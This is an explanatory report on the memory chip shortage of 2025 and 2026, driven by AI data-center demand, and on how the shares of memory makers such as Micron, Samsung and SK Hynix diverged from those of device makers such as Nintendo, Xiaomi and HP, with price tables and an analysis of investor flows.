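# The stock market split between memory makers and device makers in the 2026 chip shortage

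## Memory chips, their makers and the shortage of 2025 and 2026

The memory chip shortage of 2025 and 2026 affects the chips that computers, phones, game consoles and servers use to hold data. It began in the autumn of 2025, when companies building data centers for artificial intelligence started ordering more memory than the industry could make, and prices then rose several-fold. On 13 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that shares of memory makers such as Micron and Samsung had reached record highs, while the cost of memory was holding back device makers such as HP and Nintendo. The Straits Times in Singapore ran the story as *Deepening memory chip crunch widens gap between stock winners, losers* (2026). Higher chip prices increase memory makers' income and device makers' costs, and can make laptops and consoles more expensive.

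### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM, short for dynamic random-access memory, is the working memory that holds the programs and data a device is using. It loses them when the power goes off. PCs and servers use DDR4 or, in newer machines, DDR5. Phones use a low-power version, LPDDR, and graphics cards use GDDR.

NAND is flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. Phones use it to store photos and apps. Memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs) also use it, and SSDs have largely replaced hard disks in laptops. Data centers buy larger and faster versions called enterprise SSDs.

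High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed right beside an AI processor. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains that an AI server needs memory that delivers data fast enough to keep the processor from waiting. Stacking the chips lets a lot of data move at once. HBM matters to the shortage because, as a form of DRAM, it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories.

Very few companies make DRAM or NAND. The table gives each large maker's share of world revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as estimated by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The DRAM figures come from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) and the NAND figures from UDN's *集邦：第3季全球前五大NAND品牌營收季增25.2% Kioxia重回第三名* (2026). SK Hynix's NAND share is calculated from its revenue.

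| Memory maker | Country | Share of DRAM revenue | Share of NAND revenue | Makes HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | 37.8% | 27.9% | Yes |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 28.7% | about 18% | Yes |
| Micron | United States | 20.6% | 14.5% | Yes |
| Kioxia | Japan | none | 15.0% | No |
| SanDisk | United States | none | 11.0% | No |

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together took 87% of DRAM revenue. Most of the rest went to China's CXMT. Another research firm, Counterpoint, put CXMT's share at 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A few Taiwanese companies, the largest being Nanya, make older types of DRAM that the big three have been abandoning.

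The NAND market is somewhat less concentrated. Besides the five companies in the table, it includes China's YMTC, whose low prices make its share of volume larger than its share of revenue. Counterpoint ranked YMTC third in the world by quantity shipped, with 16%, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026).

### How AI servers caused the shortage

Chip factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, which are then cut up, and a factory can process only a limited number of wafers a month. Micron has told investors that HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising, according to S&P Global (2026). Ellie Wang, a TrendForce researcher, put the ratio at three to four in November 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall* (2026).

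If a factory switches a tenth of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, and HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit, those wafers yield a third of the bits they did before. The factory's output of ordinary DRAM falls by 10% and its total output of bits by almost 7%, even though it processes as many wafers as before.

Much of what happened in 2026 involved memory other than HBM, though most short accounts of the shortage cover only HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, the current generation of HBM still sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, so memory makers had a clear reason to favor it. But TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM early in 2026, and said makers might then move capacity back to DDR5 for servers. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) explains the reasoning. Demand from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies,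 which build most AI data centers, had also broadened beyond specialized AI machines. In the last quarter of 2025 they bought memory of many sizes for general-purpose servers too, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

Counterpoint attributes the wider demand to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. Much of that work runs on a server's central processor, which uses ordinary DRAM. According to Counterpoint figures in iFeng's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), cloud operators now install two AI processors for each central processor, down from four, and the DRAM attached to each central processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks has nearly tripled, to 1.5 terabytes. HBM revenue almost doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but DDR revenue grew by 500%, so HBM's share of the DRAM market shrank.

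NAND became scarce partly because DRAM was so profitable. Running AI models for users requires fast storage as well as working memory, and North American cloud companies began buying enterprise SSDs in bulk in late 2025. Orders for the first quarter of 2026 far exceeded what factories could produce. Memory makers still converted some NAND production lines to DRAM because they expected to earn more from DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026).

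Weak sales did not lower memory prices for device makers. Notebook shipments were falling in early 2026, which would ordinarily have made PC memory cheaper. Instead, its price rose because memory makers cut supply to PC companies, and some of those companies had to buy through middlemen at higher prices. Graphics memory also became more expensive despite falling demand, because GDDR shares production capacity with DDR5. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) describes both cases. Console and laptop companies were in effect bidding for the same wafers as data center owners, who were willing to pay more.

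Higher prices should eventually bring more supply, but this takes years because a memory factory needs cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, before machines can be installed. In December 2025 Micron told investors that it was maximizing output from its existing plants while investing in new cleanroom space, and that it expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026. In September 2026 the company raised its construction budget again, and its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said most of the extra money would speed up cleanroom space for late 2028 and after, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). TechRadar reports that two large Korean projects, Samsung's fifth plant at Pyeongtaek and SK Hynix's cluster at Yongin, should start up between 2028 and 2030.

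Until then, makers can add output mainly by upgrading their existing lines, which has added little so far. According to Counterpoint figures reported by iFeng, DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier. Nearly all of that increase came from higher prices, as shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%.

### Contract prices and spot prices

The same chip can have two quite different prices. Large buyers such as HP or Amazon negotiate a contract price with a memory maker for a month, a quarter or longer, while traders and smaller buyers pay the spot price for immediate delivery. In November 2026 a common 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $28 on contract, according to HeadTopics' *AI 수요에도 D램 상승세 둔화, 낸드 23개월 만에 하락 전환* (2026). On 27 November it cost $42.71 on the spot market, about 50% more, according to Kwon's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026).

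Spot prices get more attention because they move daily and tend to change direction first, but the spot market is small. Most flash memory, for instance, is sold on contract, and contract prices follow spot prices weeks or months later, as TechRadar explains. Memory makers' revenue and device makers' costs therefore depend mostly on contract prices. The Korean brokerage KB Securities made this point in late November, when spot prices were falling and investors were selling chip shares, according to *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026).

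The timing of a contract can greatly affect a company's results. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Samsung's average selling price for DRAM rose by about 40%, while Micron's rose by about 17%. According to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, this was because Micron had negotiated its prices earlier than its Korean rivals, before the steepest part of the rise.

Longer contracts became common during 2026. They fix the quantity in advance and either fix the price or let it move within a set range, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026). By the fourth quarter, price ceilings in these contracts applied to nearly half of all DRAM purchases, according to TrendForce's estimate in UDN. The prices individual buyers pay therefore vary widely around the average contract price. A cloud company with a price ceiling may be paying well below the current market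 rate, while a device maker that renegotiates every quarter has no such protection.

### Prices from September 2025 to December 2026

The table shows TrendForce's estimates of quarter-to-quarter changes in contract prices for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, and for NAND. Only the first row covers a quarter that had already ended. The others are forecasts, several of which TrendForce revised. The table omits the second quarter of 2026 because the only figure for it comes from press reports.

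| Quarter | DRAM contract price | NAND contract price | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | up 45–50% | up 33–38% | January and February 2026 |
| January–March 2026 | up 90–95% | up 55–60% | 2 February 2026 |
| July–September 2026 | up 13–18% | up 10–15% | 3 July 2026 |
| October–December 2026 | up 10–15% | up 15–20%, later cut to 8–13% | 30 September and November 2026 |

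Memory prices rose faster than forecasters expected. On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the firm's forecast for that quarter's DRAM price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%. The actual increase was about twice that. By then, sellers in the spot market were holding chips back, hoping for higher prices, and in one week of November the spot price of a standard NAND wafer rose 17% to $6.46, according to TrendForce's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update* (2025). In early January, the firm expected DRAM contract prices to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026. A month later it expected a rise of 90–95%, with PC memory prices more than doubling, which would be the largest quarterly increase it had ever recorded.

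On 10 February 2026 Bloomberg reported that DRAM spot prices had risen more than 600% in a few months, to over seven times their earlier level. The Business Times also ran the story, as *Memory chip squeeze wreaks havoc in markets, with more to come*. Contract prices rose much less. TrendForce's two quarterly increases compound to between 2.8 and 2.9 times the September level by the end of March, so the spot figure greatly overstates the increase in what HP or Nintendo was paying.

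Contract prices partly caught up in the spring. By mid-May they had risen nearly 400% for DRAM and more than 600% for NAND since the end of September, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times. The DRAM figure is consistent with the others. Prices had to rise roughly another 70 to 80% to go from 2.8 or 2.9 times the September price to nearly five times, and press reports collected in ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) put the second-quarter increase at about 80%.

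Bloomberg's NAND figure is harder to reconcile with TrendForce's averages, which imply that contract prices had only a little more than doubled by the end of March and would have had to triple again within weeks to match it. Bloomberg was probably following one benchmark chip. The usual benchmark is an older type, called MLC, found in memory cards and USB sticks. Its contract price rose fourteenfold, from $2.20 in January 2025 to $30.60 in September 2026, according to HeadTopics. Few device makers' costs would have risen by as much, because phones and laptops mostly use other kinds of NAND.

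Price increases slowed in the summer. PC and phone companies were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and the long-term agreements were starting to restrain server prices. Estimates of the slowdown differ. Press reports in ITHome put the third-quarter DRAM increase at about 40%, well above TrendForce's 13–18%. Total DRAM revenue rose 24.5% that quarter while shipments were growing, so the average price cannot have risen by 40%, though some buyers may have paid that much more. Meanwhile, spot prices for DDR5 modules were setting records, Han reported on 21 July in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (2026).

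NAND prices began to fall before DRAM prices. The spot price of the standard NAND wafer rose from $6.46 in November 2025 to a peak of $21.20 in mid-August 2026, then fell to $13.79 by 23 November, according to HeadTopics' *HBM 가격 급등, 낸드플래시 하락세...메모리 반도체 양극화 심화* (2026). That was 35% below the peak but still more than twice the price a year earlier. TechRadar attributes the earlier fall partly to NAND having six large suppliers, compared with three for DRAM, and partly to old production lines that make up 20 to 30% of the world's NAND capacity, are poorly suited to data center products and keep making ordinary flash regardless of demand.

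By the end of November, only older chips had clearly fallen in price on the DRAM spot market. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip fell from about $46.80 at the start of the month to $43.32 on 24 November, according to GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам’ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026), and then slipped a little further. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip stayed just over $60. DDR4 was selling far above its contract price, so some of the decline may have been the spot price moving back toward the contract price.

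DRAM contract prices, which matter more for company results, were still rising. The price of DDR4 for PCs rose 1.8% in November to a record $28, its eighth monthly increase in a row, after rises of between 4% and 25% in earlier months. The benchmark MLC NAND chip fell 8%, to $28.20, its first drop in 23 months. Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) reports that the price fell because the chip had become so expensive and hard to obtain that customers switched to other types. Some coverage treated the drop as a turning point for NAND as a whole, but TrendForce still expected average NAND contract prices to end the quarter higher. According to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026), the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported on 2 December that DRAM was at a record price for the tenth month running, more than twice its price at the end of 2025, and that some buyers in China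 and elsewhere were now putting off purchases.

### Costs and margins

The effect of such prices on a device maker depends on how much of its costs are memory and how much bargaining power it has to secure chips or charge its customers more, according to Fabien Yip, an analyst at the broker IG quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times. Companies and analysts describe these effects using a few standard terms. The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one device. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research, marketing and administration, but before interest and tax. Pass-through is the part of a cost increase that a company recovers by raising its own prices. For example, a console maker that pays $40 more for memory per console and raises its price by $30 has passed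 through three-quarters of the increase.

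## Share prices from September 2025 to December 2026

Share prices react to a shortage sooner than company accounts do, because investors trade on expected earnings. Micron's shares rose 41% in September 2025, before the steepest increases in memory prices, according to the daily closing prices in TipRanks' *Micron (MU) Historical Prices*. Bloomberg compared the shares of memory makers and device makers in February and May 2026 and found a very wide gap both times. By December the memory makers had lost much of their gain, and whether they had beaten device makers depended heavily on the start date of the comparison.

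### Bloomberg's comparisons of February and May 2026

From the end of September 2025 to February 2026, a basket of memory makers that included Samsung gained more than 160%, while a global gauge of consumer electronics companies lost 12%, according to Bloomberg's report in The Business Times. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, rose more than 150%. Among makers of less advanced chips, Kioxia and Nanya each gained about 280%, and SanDisk gained more than 400%.

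Some of the companies whose shares fell buy little memory themselves. Shares of Logitech, a Swiss maker of mice, keyboards and other accessories, had fallen about 30% from their November peak because investors expected higher memory prices to reduce PC sales.

The Straits Times reported that between the start of 2026 and 13 May, Bloomberg's gauge of memory shares rose about 120% and its gauge of consumer electronics shares rose about 3%. Over the same period, SanDisk rose more than 500% and Kioxia more than 360%. Nintendo fell more than 30%, Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, fell 20%, and Canon, which makes copiers and cameras, fell 10%. Samsung's market value had passed $1 trillion shortly before 13 May.

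Bloomberg also found that companies had mentioned memory pricing more than 550 times in earnings calls and quarterly reports since January, already more than in any full year since the data began in 1999. The count measures attention and is a poor guide to harm, because a memory maker describing its higher prices adds to it as much as a console maker warning about its costs.

The device gauge had barely moved by May, and had not fallen, although Bloomberg's headline referred to winners and losers. The entire gap of about 117 percentage points came from gains at a few memory makers. Even in February, the fall in device shares accounted for only 12 of the roughly 172 points between the two groups.

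The gauge rose 3% even though companies such as Nintendo and Xiaomi fell by 20 or 30%, so other device makers must have risen. A 3% gain may still be a poor result if shares in general rose by more, but neither comparison includes the wider market.

The choice of companies affects the memory side too. Micron rose 172% from its last close of 2025 to its close on 14 May 2026. Stock Alarm's *Micron Technology, Inc* gives the first price as $285.41, and the second, $776.01, is calculated from the next day's figures in Stock Unlock's *MU*. Micron, SanDisk and Kioxia had all risen by well over 120%, so Bloomberg's gauge must also contain companies that gained less. A basket of only the best-known memory makers would probably have shown an even wider gap.

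The start date matters at least as much. Between the end of September and the end of December 2025, Micron's shares rose 71% and Samsung's rose more than 40%, and a year-to-date figure leaves out those gains. Counting from the end of September leaves out Micron's 41% gain during that month. Bloomberg's two results cannot be added together because both periods include January and early February.

Other news also moved these shares. Micron lost a fifth of its value between 10 and 20 November 2025, even though spot prices for flash memory were jumping that month. Xiaomi faced fierce competition in the Chinese car market as well as memory costs, according to *Xiaomi Aktie* (2026) on the German site AktienCheck. Some analysts blamed Nintendo's slow console sales on the lack of a blockbuster game, as reported in International Business Times' *Nintendo Shares Climb 2.5% in Tokyo as Switch 2 Faces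 Holiday Test* (2026). Comparing two baskets over several months cannot separate such causes from the price of memory.

### Share prices after cost warnings

A sharp fall the day after a company warns about memory is better evidence than a longer decline, because fewer other events can affect the price in a day. On 5 February 2026, shares of Qualcomm, which designs smartphone processors, fell more than 8% after the company signaled that a lack of memory would limit phone production. A phone maker that cannot get memory has no use for the processor either. Nintendo warned in the same period that the shortage would reduce its margins, and the next day its shares fell the most in 18 months. They fell again on 11 May, after another warning about memory costs.

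By then investors already knew that memory was expensive. Charu Chanana, chief investment strategist at the broker Saxo, told Bloomberg in February that share prices probably already reflected the higher cost, and that investors were starting to question how long the shortage would last. Vivian Pai, a fund manager at Fidelity International, thought most valuations still assumed that conditions would return to normal within one or two quarters. If they were right, the falls in Nintendo's shares had more to do with how long investors expected costs to stay high than with that quarter's costs.

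These one-day moves are also an imperfect measure of how investors react to a cost warning. A company usually gives the warning together with its results and sales forecast, and investors respond to all three compared with what they had expected. Two cases from November 2026 show how large this effect can be.

Xiaomi and HP, both burdened by the memory shortage, reported results on 24 November. Xiaomi's profit had more than halved. Its shares fell in European trading, then rose by as much as 8.2% in Hong Kong the following day because the results were better than investors had feared, according to AktienCheck's *Xiaomi Aktienanalyse* (2026). HP gave a cautious forecast for 2027. Its shares first dropped more than 3% but were up almost 10% the next morning, according to International Business Times' *HP Stock Soars Nearly 10% As Fiscal Fourth-Quarter Earnings And Revenue Beat*.

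A week later Xiaomi's shares moved the other way, falling 3.2% on 2 December to HK$24.82, their lowest in a month and a half. The fall came after the company raised phone and tablet prices because of memory and component costs, according to RYT9's *หุ้น Xiaomi ร่วง 3.2% หลังขึ้นราคาสมาร์ตโฟน-แท็บเล็ต*. The timing is consistent with the price rises causing the fall, but the Hong Kong market was weak that day, and investors were also worried that one of Xiaomi's founders might soon be free to sell shares. A 3% fall in those conditions is much weaker evidence of the shortage's effect than Qualcomm's 8%.

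### The fall from June to November 2026

Memory shares kept rising for about six weeks after Bloomberg's May report. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, is a convenient measure of them because Samsung and SK Hynix make up about half of its value. The index stood at 3,424.60 at the end of September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cautious Mood in Korean Stock Market Ahead of Holiday*, and at 7,844.01 on 13 May 2026, according to finanzen.at (2026). It reached its highest close, 9,114.55, on 22 June. Four days later Micron reached $1,255, its high for the year according to finanzen.ch's *Micron Technology Aktie News* (2026). That was seven and a half times its price at the end of September 2025.

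By 23 November, five months after its peak, the Kospi had fallen about 48%. International Business Times' *Why Is the Kospi Collapsing?* (2026) lists fading confidence in AI spending as the main reason, followed by trouble at Nvidia, lower forecasts for memory profits and persistent selling by foreign investors. The first large fall came before most of these developments.

#### Summer: high expectations and borrowed money

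In July Micron's closing price dropped below $800, more than a third below its June high. During the summer rout in Seoul, SK Hynix reported that its profit had risen sixfold, but investors had expected more. Its shares fell nearly 20% before closing down 9.6%. Samsung's fell by as much as 14% the same day and closed down 5.2%. In an account carried by Euronext, one investor said the shares falling most were those bought with the most borrowed money. Borrowing makes a decline steeper because investors who can't cover their loans have to sell, regardless of the company's results.

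Korean chip shares partly recovered in August, rising for two days on hopes that Samsung and SK Hynix would pay more to shareholders. Then, on 24 August, Samsung fell 8.7% and the Kospi closed at 6,696.96, as reported in The Korea Times' *KOSPI plunges more than 3% as Samsung, SK hynix shares tumble* (2026). That left the index 27% below its peak. Micron did better and was back above $1,000 by October.

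#### October: inflation and a Chinese competitor

On 13 October the Kospi fell more than 5%, its fifth losing day in a row. The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall to renewed worries about AI and inflation.

In the same month, China's CXMT presented an advanced DRAM design. Investors feared that Chinese factories would add supply and push memory prices down, a risk that depends on how much CXMT can produce. Micron's shares fell 14.6% in a week, and falls in Samsung and SK Hynix shares helped trigger a trading halt on the Korean market.

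CXMT was only one reason for that week's losses. US inflation was higher than expected, which made further interest rate increases more likely, and investors were uneasy about AI companies borrowing to build data centers. A fund that tracks the whole semiconductor industry lost nearly 12%, so most of Micron's fall was shared by chip companies that do not compete with CXMT. International Business Times' *Micron Stock Rises 4% as Memory Chipmakers Recover After 15% Weekly Plunge* reports these figures and adds that some analysts considered the Chinese threat exaggerated in the near term.

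#### November: data centers, Nvidia and the banks

On 4 November Micron closed below $800 for the first time since July, even though it had reported record profits and signed contracts running to 2030 (Ehsan, 2026, *Micron Just Closed Below $800 for the First Time Since July*). The following night the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, fell 12.25%. *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (Choi, 2026) linked the sell-off to delays in building data centers and to the US midterm elections. The Democrats had won decisively and wanted stricter rules for new data centers, according to HeadTopics' *코스피 5,275선 회복, 연말 반등세 전망과 주요 리스크 분석* (2026).

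The Korea Exchange triggered a circuit breaker three minutes after opening on 6 November. This rule stops all trading for 20 minutes when the market falls too fast. After trading resumed, the index dropped below 5,000 for the first time since January, and by mid-morning SK Hynix was down 10.3% and Samsung 8% (Park, 2026, *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix*).

The next shock was a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose AI processors use much of the world's HBM. It unsettled investors in chip shares around the world, and on 16 November the Korean market fell more than 3%. Morgan Stanley had already lowered its price targets for both Korean companies because it expected memory profits to drop in 2028, and Goldman Sachs did the same on 22 November.

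Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record. They rose 17% that day, but the main US indexes each lost about 2%. One theory in Seoul was that the listing had drawn in money that would otherwise have gone into other shares. The Kospi lost another 5.2% on 20 November and closed at 4,869.96, its lowest since mid-January. International Business Times' *KOSPI Crashes 5% Below 4,900 as Samsung, SK Hynix Sink* also cites worries about US limits on chip exports to China as a cause.

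The market jumped on 24 November on news that Nvidia had reinstated Huang, but lost the entire gain the next day. On 25 November Samsung fell 9.9% to 170,700 won and SK Hynix 11.1% to 1.03 million won, taking the Kospi down to 4,697.51. Traders blamed the banks' lower targets and the prospect of new US tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*. That morning the exchange used its milder trading curb, the sidecar, which suspends automated sell orders for five minutes. It was the 62nd sidecar of the year, counting those for both rises and falls, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

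Micron's shares also reached their low in late November, at less than $600. They had lost more than half their value since June (onvista, *Microns Aktie kann wieder auf 1.000 Dollar steigen*).

Newspapers name a cause for every large fall on the day it happens, and several of these days had more than one possible cause. Most of the reported triggers concerned the future of AI data centers or the state of financial markets. Only CXMT's announcement and the banks' forecasts were about the supply of memory, and both concerned later years. None of the falls followed a drop in DRAM contract prices, which were still rising in November. Investors can sell shares in a company whose profits are growing if they expect those profits to end sooner or be smaller than they had assumed.

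UDN's *韓股急殺！盤中上漲3%變跌逾2% OpenAI營收消息澆熄多頭夢* quotes a similar explanation for the US market from Kyle Rodda, an analyst at the trading platform Capital.com. He attributed the whole sell-off of October and November to fear that AI would earn less than expected, which would lead companies to invest less and grow more slowly.

### The rebound of late November and early December

The Kospi rose for six trading days in a row from 26 November. By 1 December investors had the encouraging news that South Korea's November exports had doubled from a year earlier to a record of more than $121.6 billion, mainly because of chips, and that the authorities seemed ready to activate a fund that buys shares to steady the market (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). On 3 December the index closed at 5,518.27, 17% above its low, with SK Hynix at 1.337 million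 won and Samsung at 201,000 won (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500*).

The US recovery was just as quick. Micron rose about 28% from its low within three trading days.

On 4 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's quarterly revenue was almost 20% below its internal target. The Kospi had risen as much as 3% that day but closed 5% lower, at 5,241.55. Samsung and SK Hynix each lost more than 6% (The Korea Times, *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*, 2026). OpenAI planned to spend around $750 billion on computing power through 2030, so doubts about its income raised doubts about future memory orders.

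Micron fell 4.5% to $727.08 but finished the week 12.4% higher, according to AktienCheck's *Micron Aktie* (2026). Nintendo's shares rose almost 1% the same day. AktienCheck's *Nintendo Aktie* (2026) found no company news to explain the gain and attributed it to investors moving from chip and AI shares into consumer companies. A weaker AI boom would hurt memory makers but would probably reduce what Nintendo pays for chips.

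After the autumn sell-off, the Kospi was still 53% above its level at the end of September 2025. At its lowest close in November, it had been 37% above that level. The sell-off erased the gains made since mid-January but not most of those from the first three months of the shortage.

### Gains and losses from different start dates

The table shows how six companies' share prices changed from the end of September 2025, when the shortage was beginning, from the start of 2026, and from 13 May 2026, the day of Bloomberg's second report. A fourth column covers the rebound. Changes are in local currency unless noted and exclude dividends. A dash means no comparable starting price is available.

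| Company | Latest price | From end of September 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 13 May 2026 | From late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | $727.08 (4 December) | +335% | +155% | −6% | +12% |
| Samsung | 188,800 won (4 December) | about +126% | +57% | about −35% | +11% |
| SK Hynix | 1.25 million won (4 December) | more than +150% by 10 February | – | – | +21% |
| HP | $30.68 (25 November) | about +16.5%, from late November 2025 | – | – | – |
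| Nintendo | 8,773 yen (13 November) | – | about −22%, US receipts | about +11% | – |
| Xiaomi | HK$24.82 (2 December) | about −33% in market value, November 2025 to November 2026 | more than −38% | about −22% | −12% |

Several of the starting points are approximate. Samsung's first figure starts on 22 September 2025, when its shares traded between 83,000 and 84,000 won, according to Financial News' *KOSPI, Another All-Time High... Samsung Electronics Settles at 83rd Floor* (2025). Its 1 January figure uses the last close of 2025, 119,900 won, from Stock Alarm. For May, the table uses Samsung's 22 May close of 292,500 won, reported by Financial News (2026), because the Kospi was then within four points of its 13 May level. Micron's May figure starts on 14 May.

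Each figure for Xiaomi and Nintendo since May comes from comparing two year-to-date changes. Xiaomi was down 20% for the year in mid-May and more than 38% in early December, a further fall of about 22%. Nintendo was down more than 30% in May. Its US receipts, which let Americans trade the shares in dollars, were down about 22% by mid-November, so Nintendo had recovered by roughly 11% since May. That estimate could be several percentage points off because it compares a yen price with a dollar price. The shares probably did rise, though, since the receipts traded at $13.55 on 1 December, above their 200-day average of $12.81, according to MarketBeat's *Nintendo (OTCMKTS:NTDOY) Shares Gap Down*.

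Even after the crash, memory makers' shares were clearly ahead of device makers' in December 2026, whether measured from September 2025 or from January 2026. Micron's shares more than quadrupled from September 2025, and Samsung's more than doubled. From January 2026, both had solid gains, while Nintendo and Xiaomi had large losses.

Most of the split in share prices had already happened when Bloomberg described it in May. Measured from 13 May, the division between memory makers and device makers disappears. Samsung lost about a third of its value, more than Xiaomi, and Micron fell slightly, while Nintendo, one of Bloomberg's main examples of a loser, gained.

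The rebound then favored memory makers again. In just over a week from 25 November, SK Hynix gained 21% and Samsung 11%, while Xiaomi lost 12%. Micron gained 12% in the week to 4 December, and its gain would be larger if measured from its low.

HP does not fit either group well. In May, Bloomberg named it among the companies weighed down by memory costs, but in late November its shares were about 16.5% higher than a year earlier and about 75% above their 12-month low. PC makers also faced tariffs and uneven corporate spending, so the share price alone cannot show how well HP coped with the shortage.

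Some of these results also depend heavily on the exact start date. Micron's gain is 335% measured from 30 September 2025 but 299% measured from 1 October, because the shares rose 9% that day. Moving the start from 14 May 2026 to 15 May turns a 6% loss into a 0.3% gain. Micron did very well from September 2025 whichever day is used, but whether it rose or fell after the Bloomberg report depends on the day chosen, so "roughly unchanged" is the fairest description.

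Measured from their own highs, shares in memory makers and device makers fell by similar amounts, so late buyers of either had similar losses. In early December, Micron was 42% below its high, Xiaomi 43% and Samsung about 50%, using the Samsung high of 374,500 won given in *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd (005930)* on Investing.com. In mid-November, Nintendo was 37% below its high. These highs came on different dates, and early buyers of Micron still had large gains because its shares had risen sevenfold before they fell.

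### Who sold and who bought Korean chip shares

Foreign investors sold 222 trillion won ($166 billion) more in Korean shares than they bought between 1 January and 17 November 2026, and about 85% of those net sales were in SK Hynix and Samsung, according to Korea Exchange data cited by International Business Times. In October alone, foreigners' net sales of Korean shares were almost 26 trillion won.

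Foreign investors began selling well before the market peaked. On 12 May their heavy sales helped pull the KOSPI down 2.3% (Financial News, 2026). The next afternoon the index was up more than 2%, even though foreigners had sold a net 2.9 trillion won of shares, and SK Hynix ended the day up 7.7%. Korean individuals had bought 1.5 trillion won and institutions such as pension funds and asset managers 1.3 trillion, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Surges More Than 2% to Break Above 7,800* (2026). Prices could therefore rise despite foreign selling as long as Koreans were keen enough to buy. Some of the foreign selling may simply have been funds taking profits on shares that had more than doubled.

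As prices fell, individual investors took over most of the buying, at least on the worst days. The table gives net purchases across the Korean market, including companies other than chipmakers.

| Date in 2026 | Kospi | Foreign investors | Individuals | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | up 0.4% | −1.92 trillion won | +1.06 trillion won | +0.76 trillion won |
| 16 November | down more than 3% | −1.38 trillion won | +1.34 trillion won | – |
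| 25 November | down 6.2% | −1.9 trillion won | +1.4 trillion won | −0.08 trillion won |
| 1 December | up 1.2% | +0.93 trillion won | −1.34 trillion won | −0.45 trillion won |
| 3 December | up 3.2% | +0.74 trillion won | −2.4 trillion won | +0.73 trillion won |
| 4 December | down 5.0% | −0.96 trillion won | −0.44 trillion won | +0.46 trillion won |

The figures for 25 November come from The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares retreat over 6% on revived AI uncertainties* (2026), and those for 4 December come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kospi tumbles 5% to end 6-day winning streak*.

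These totals do not prove that foreigners caused the fall, because every share sold is also bought. A price falls when sellers are more eager than buyers, which the totals do not measure. They do show that Korean individuals were taking on the risk, buying in May, when Samsung stood at almost 300,000 won, and again in November, at little more than half that price. Anyone who bought Samsung on 22 May and kept the shares had lost about 35% by 4 December.

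Individual investors had been asking the government to use its market stabilization fund, which it has activated only once since 2008, but the head of the financial regulator wanted to keep it for exceptional circumstances. Financial institutions met on 29 and 30 November to discuss enlarging the fund, and foreign investors bought more than 4 trillion won of shares over two trading days around that time, according to HeadTopics.

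Individual investors used the recovery to sell. Someone who bought at the close on 25 November and sold at the close on 3 December would have made 18% on Samsung and 30% on SK Hynix, but the daily totals don't separate people who made such gains from those selling older holdings at a loss. On 4 December, when the news about OpenAI came out, individual and foreign investors both sold, while Korean institutions were net buyers.

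## How a memory price rise changes profits and share values

Memory makers' shares lost about half their value in the second half of 2026 while contract prices for DRAM were still rising. The examples below use simple arithmetic to show how both could happen at once, and why a price rise that multiplies a memory maker's profit can leave a device maker selling at a loss. The numbers are invented, except for memory's share of the cost of a PC, which comes from HP.

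### A memory maker's profit

Suppose a chip costs $4 to make and sells for $6. The maker earns $2 on it, a gross margin of 33%. If the price rises fivefold to $30 and the cost stays at $4, the maker earns $26 per chip, thirteen times as much, and its gross margin is 87%. Micron recently reported the same margin, according to *Micron Aktie und Sandisk Aktie*, a December 2026 article on AktienCheck.

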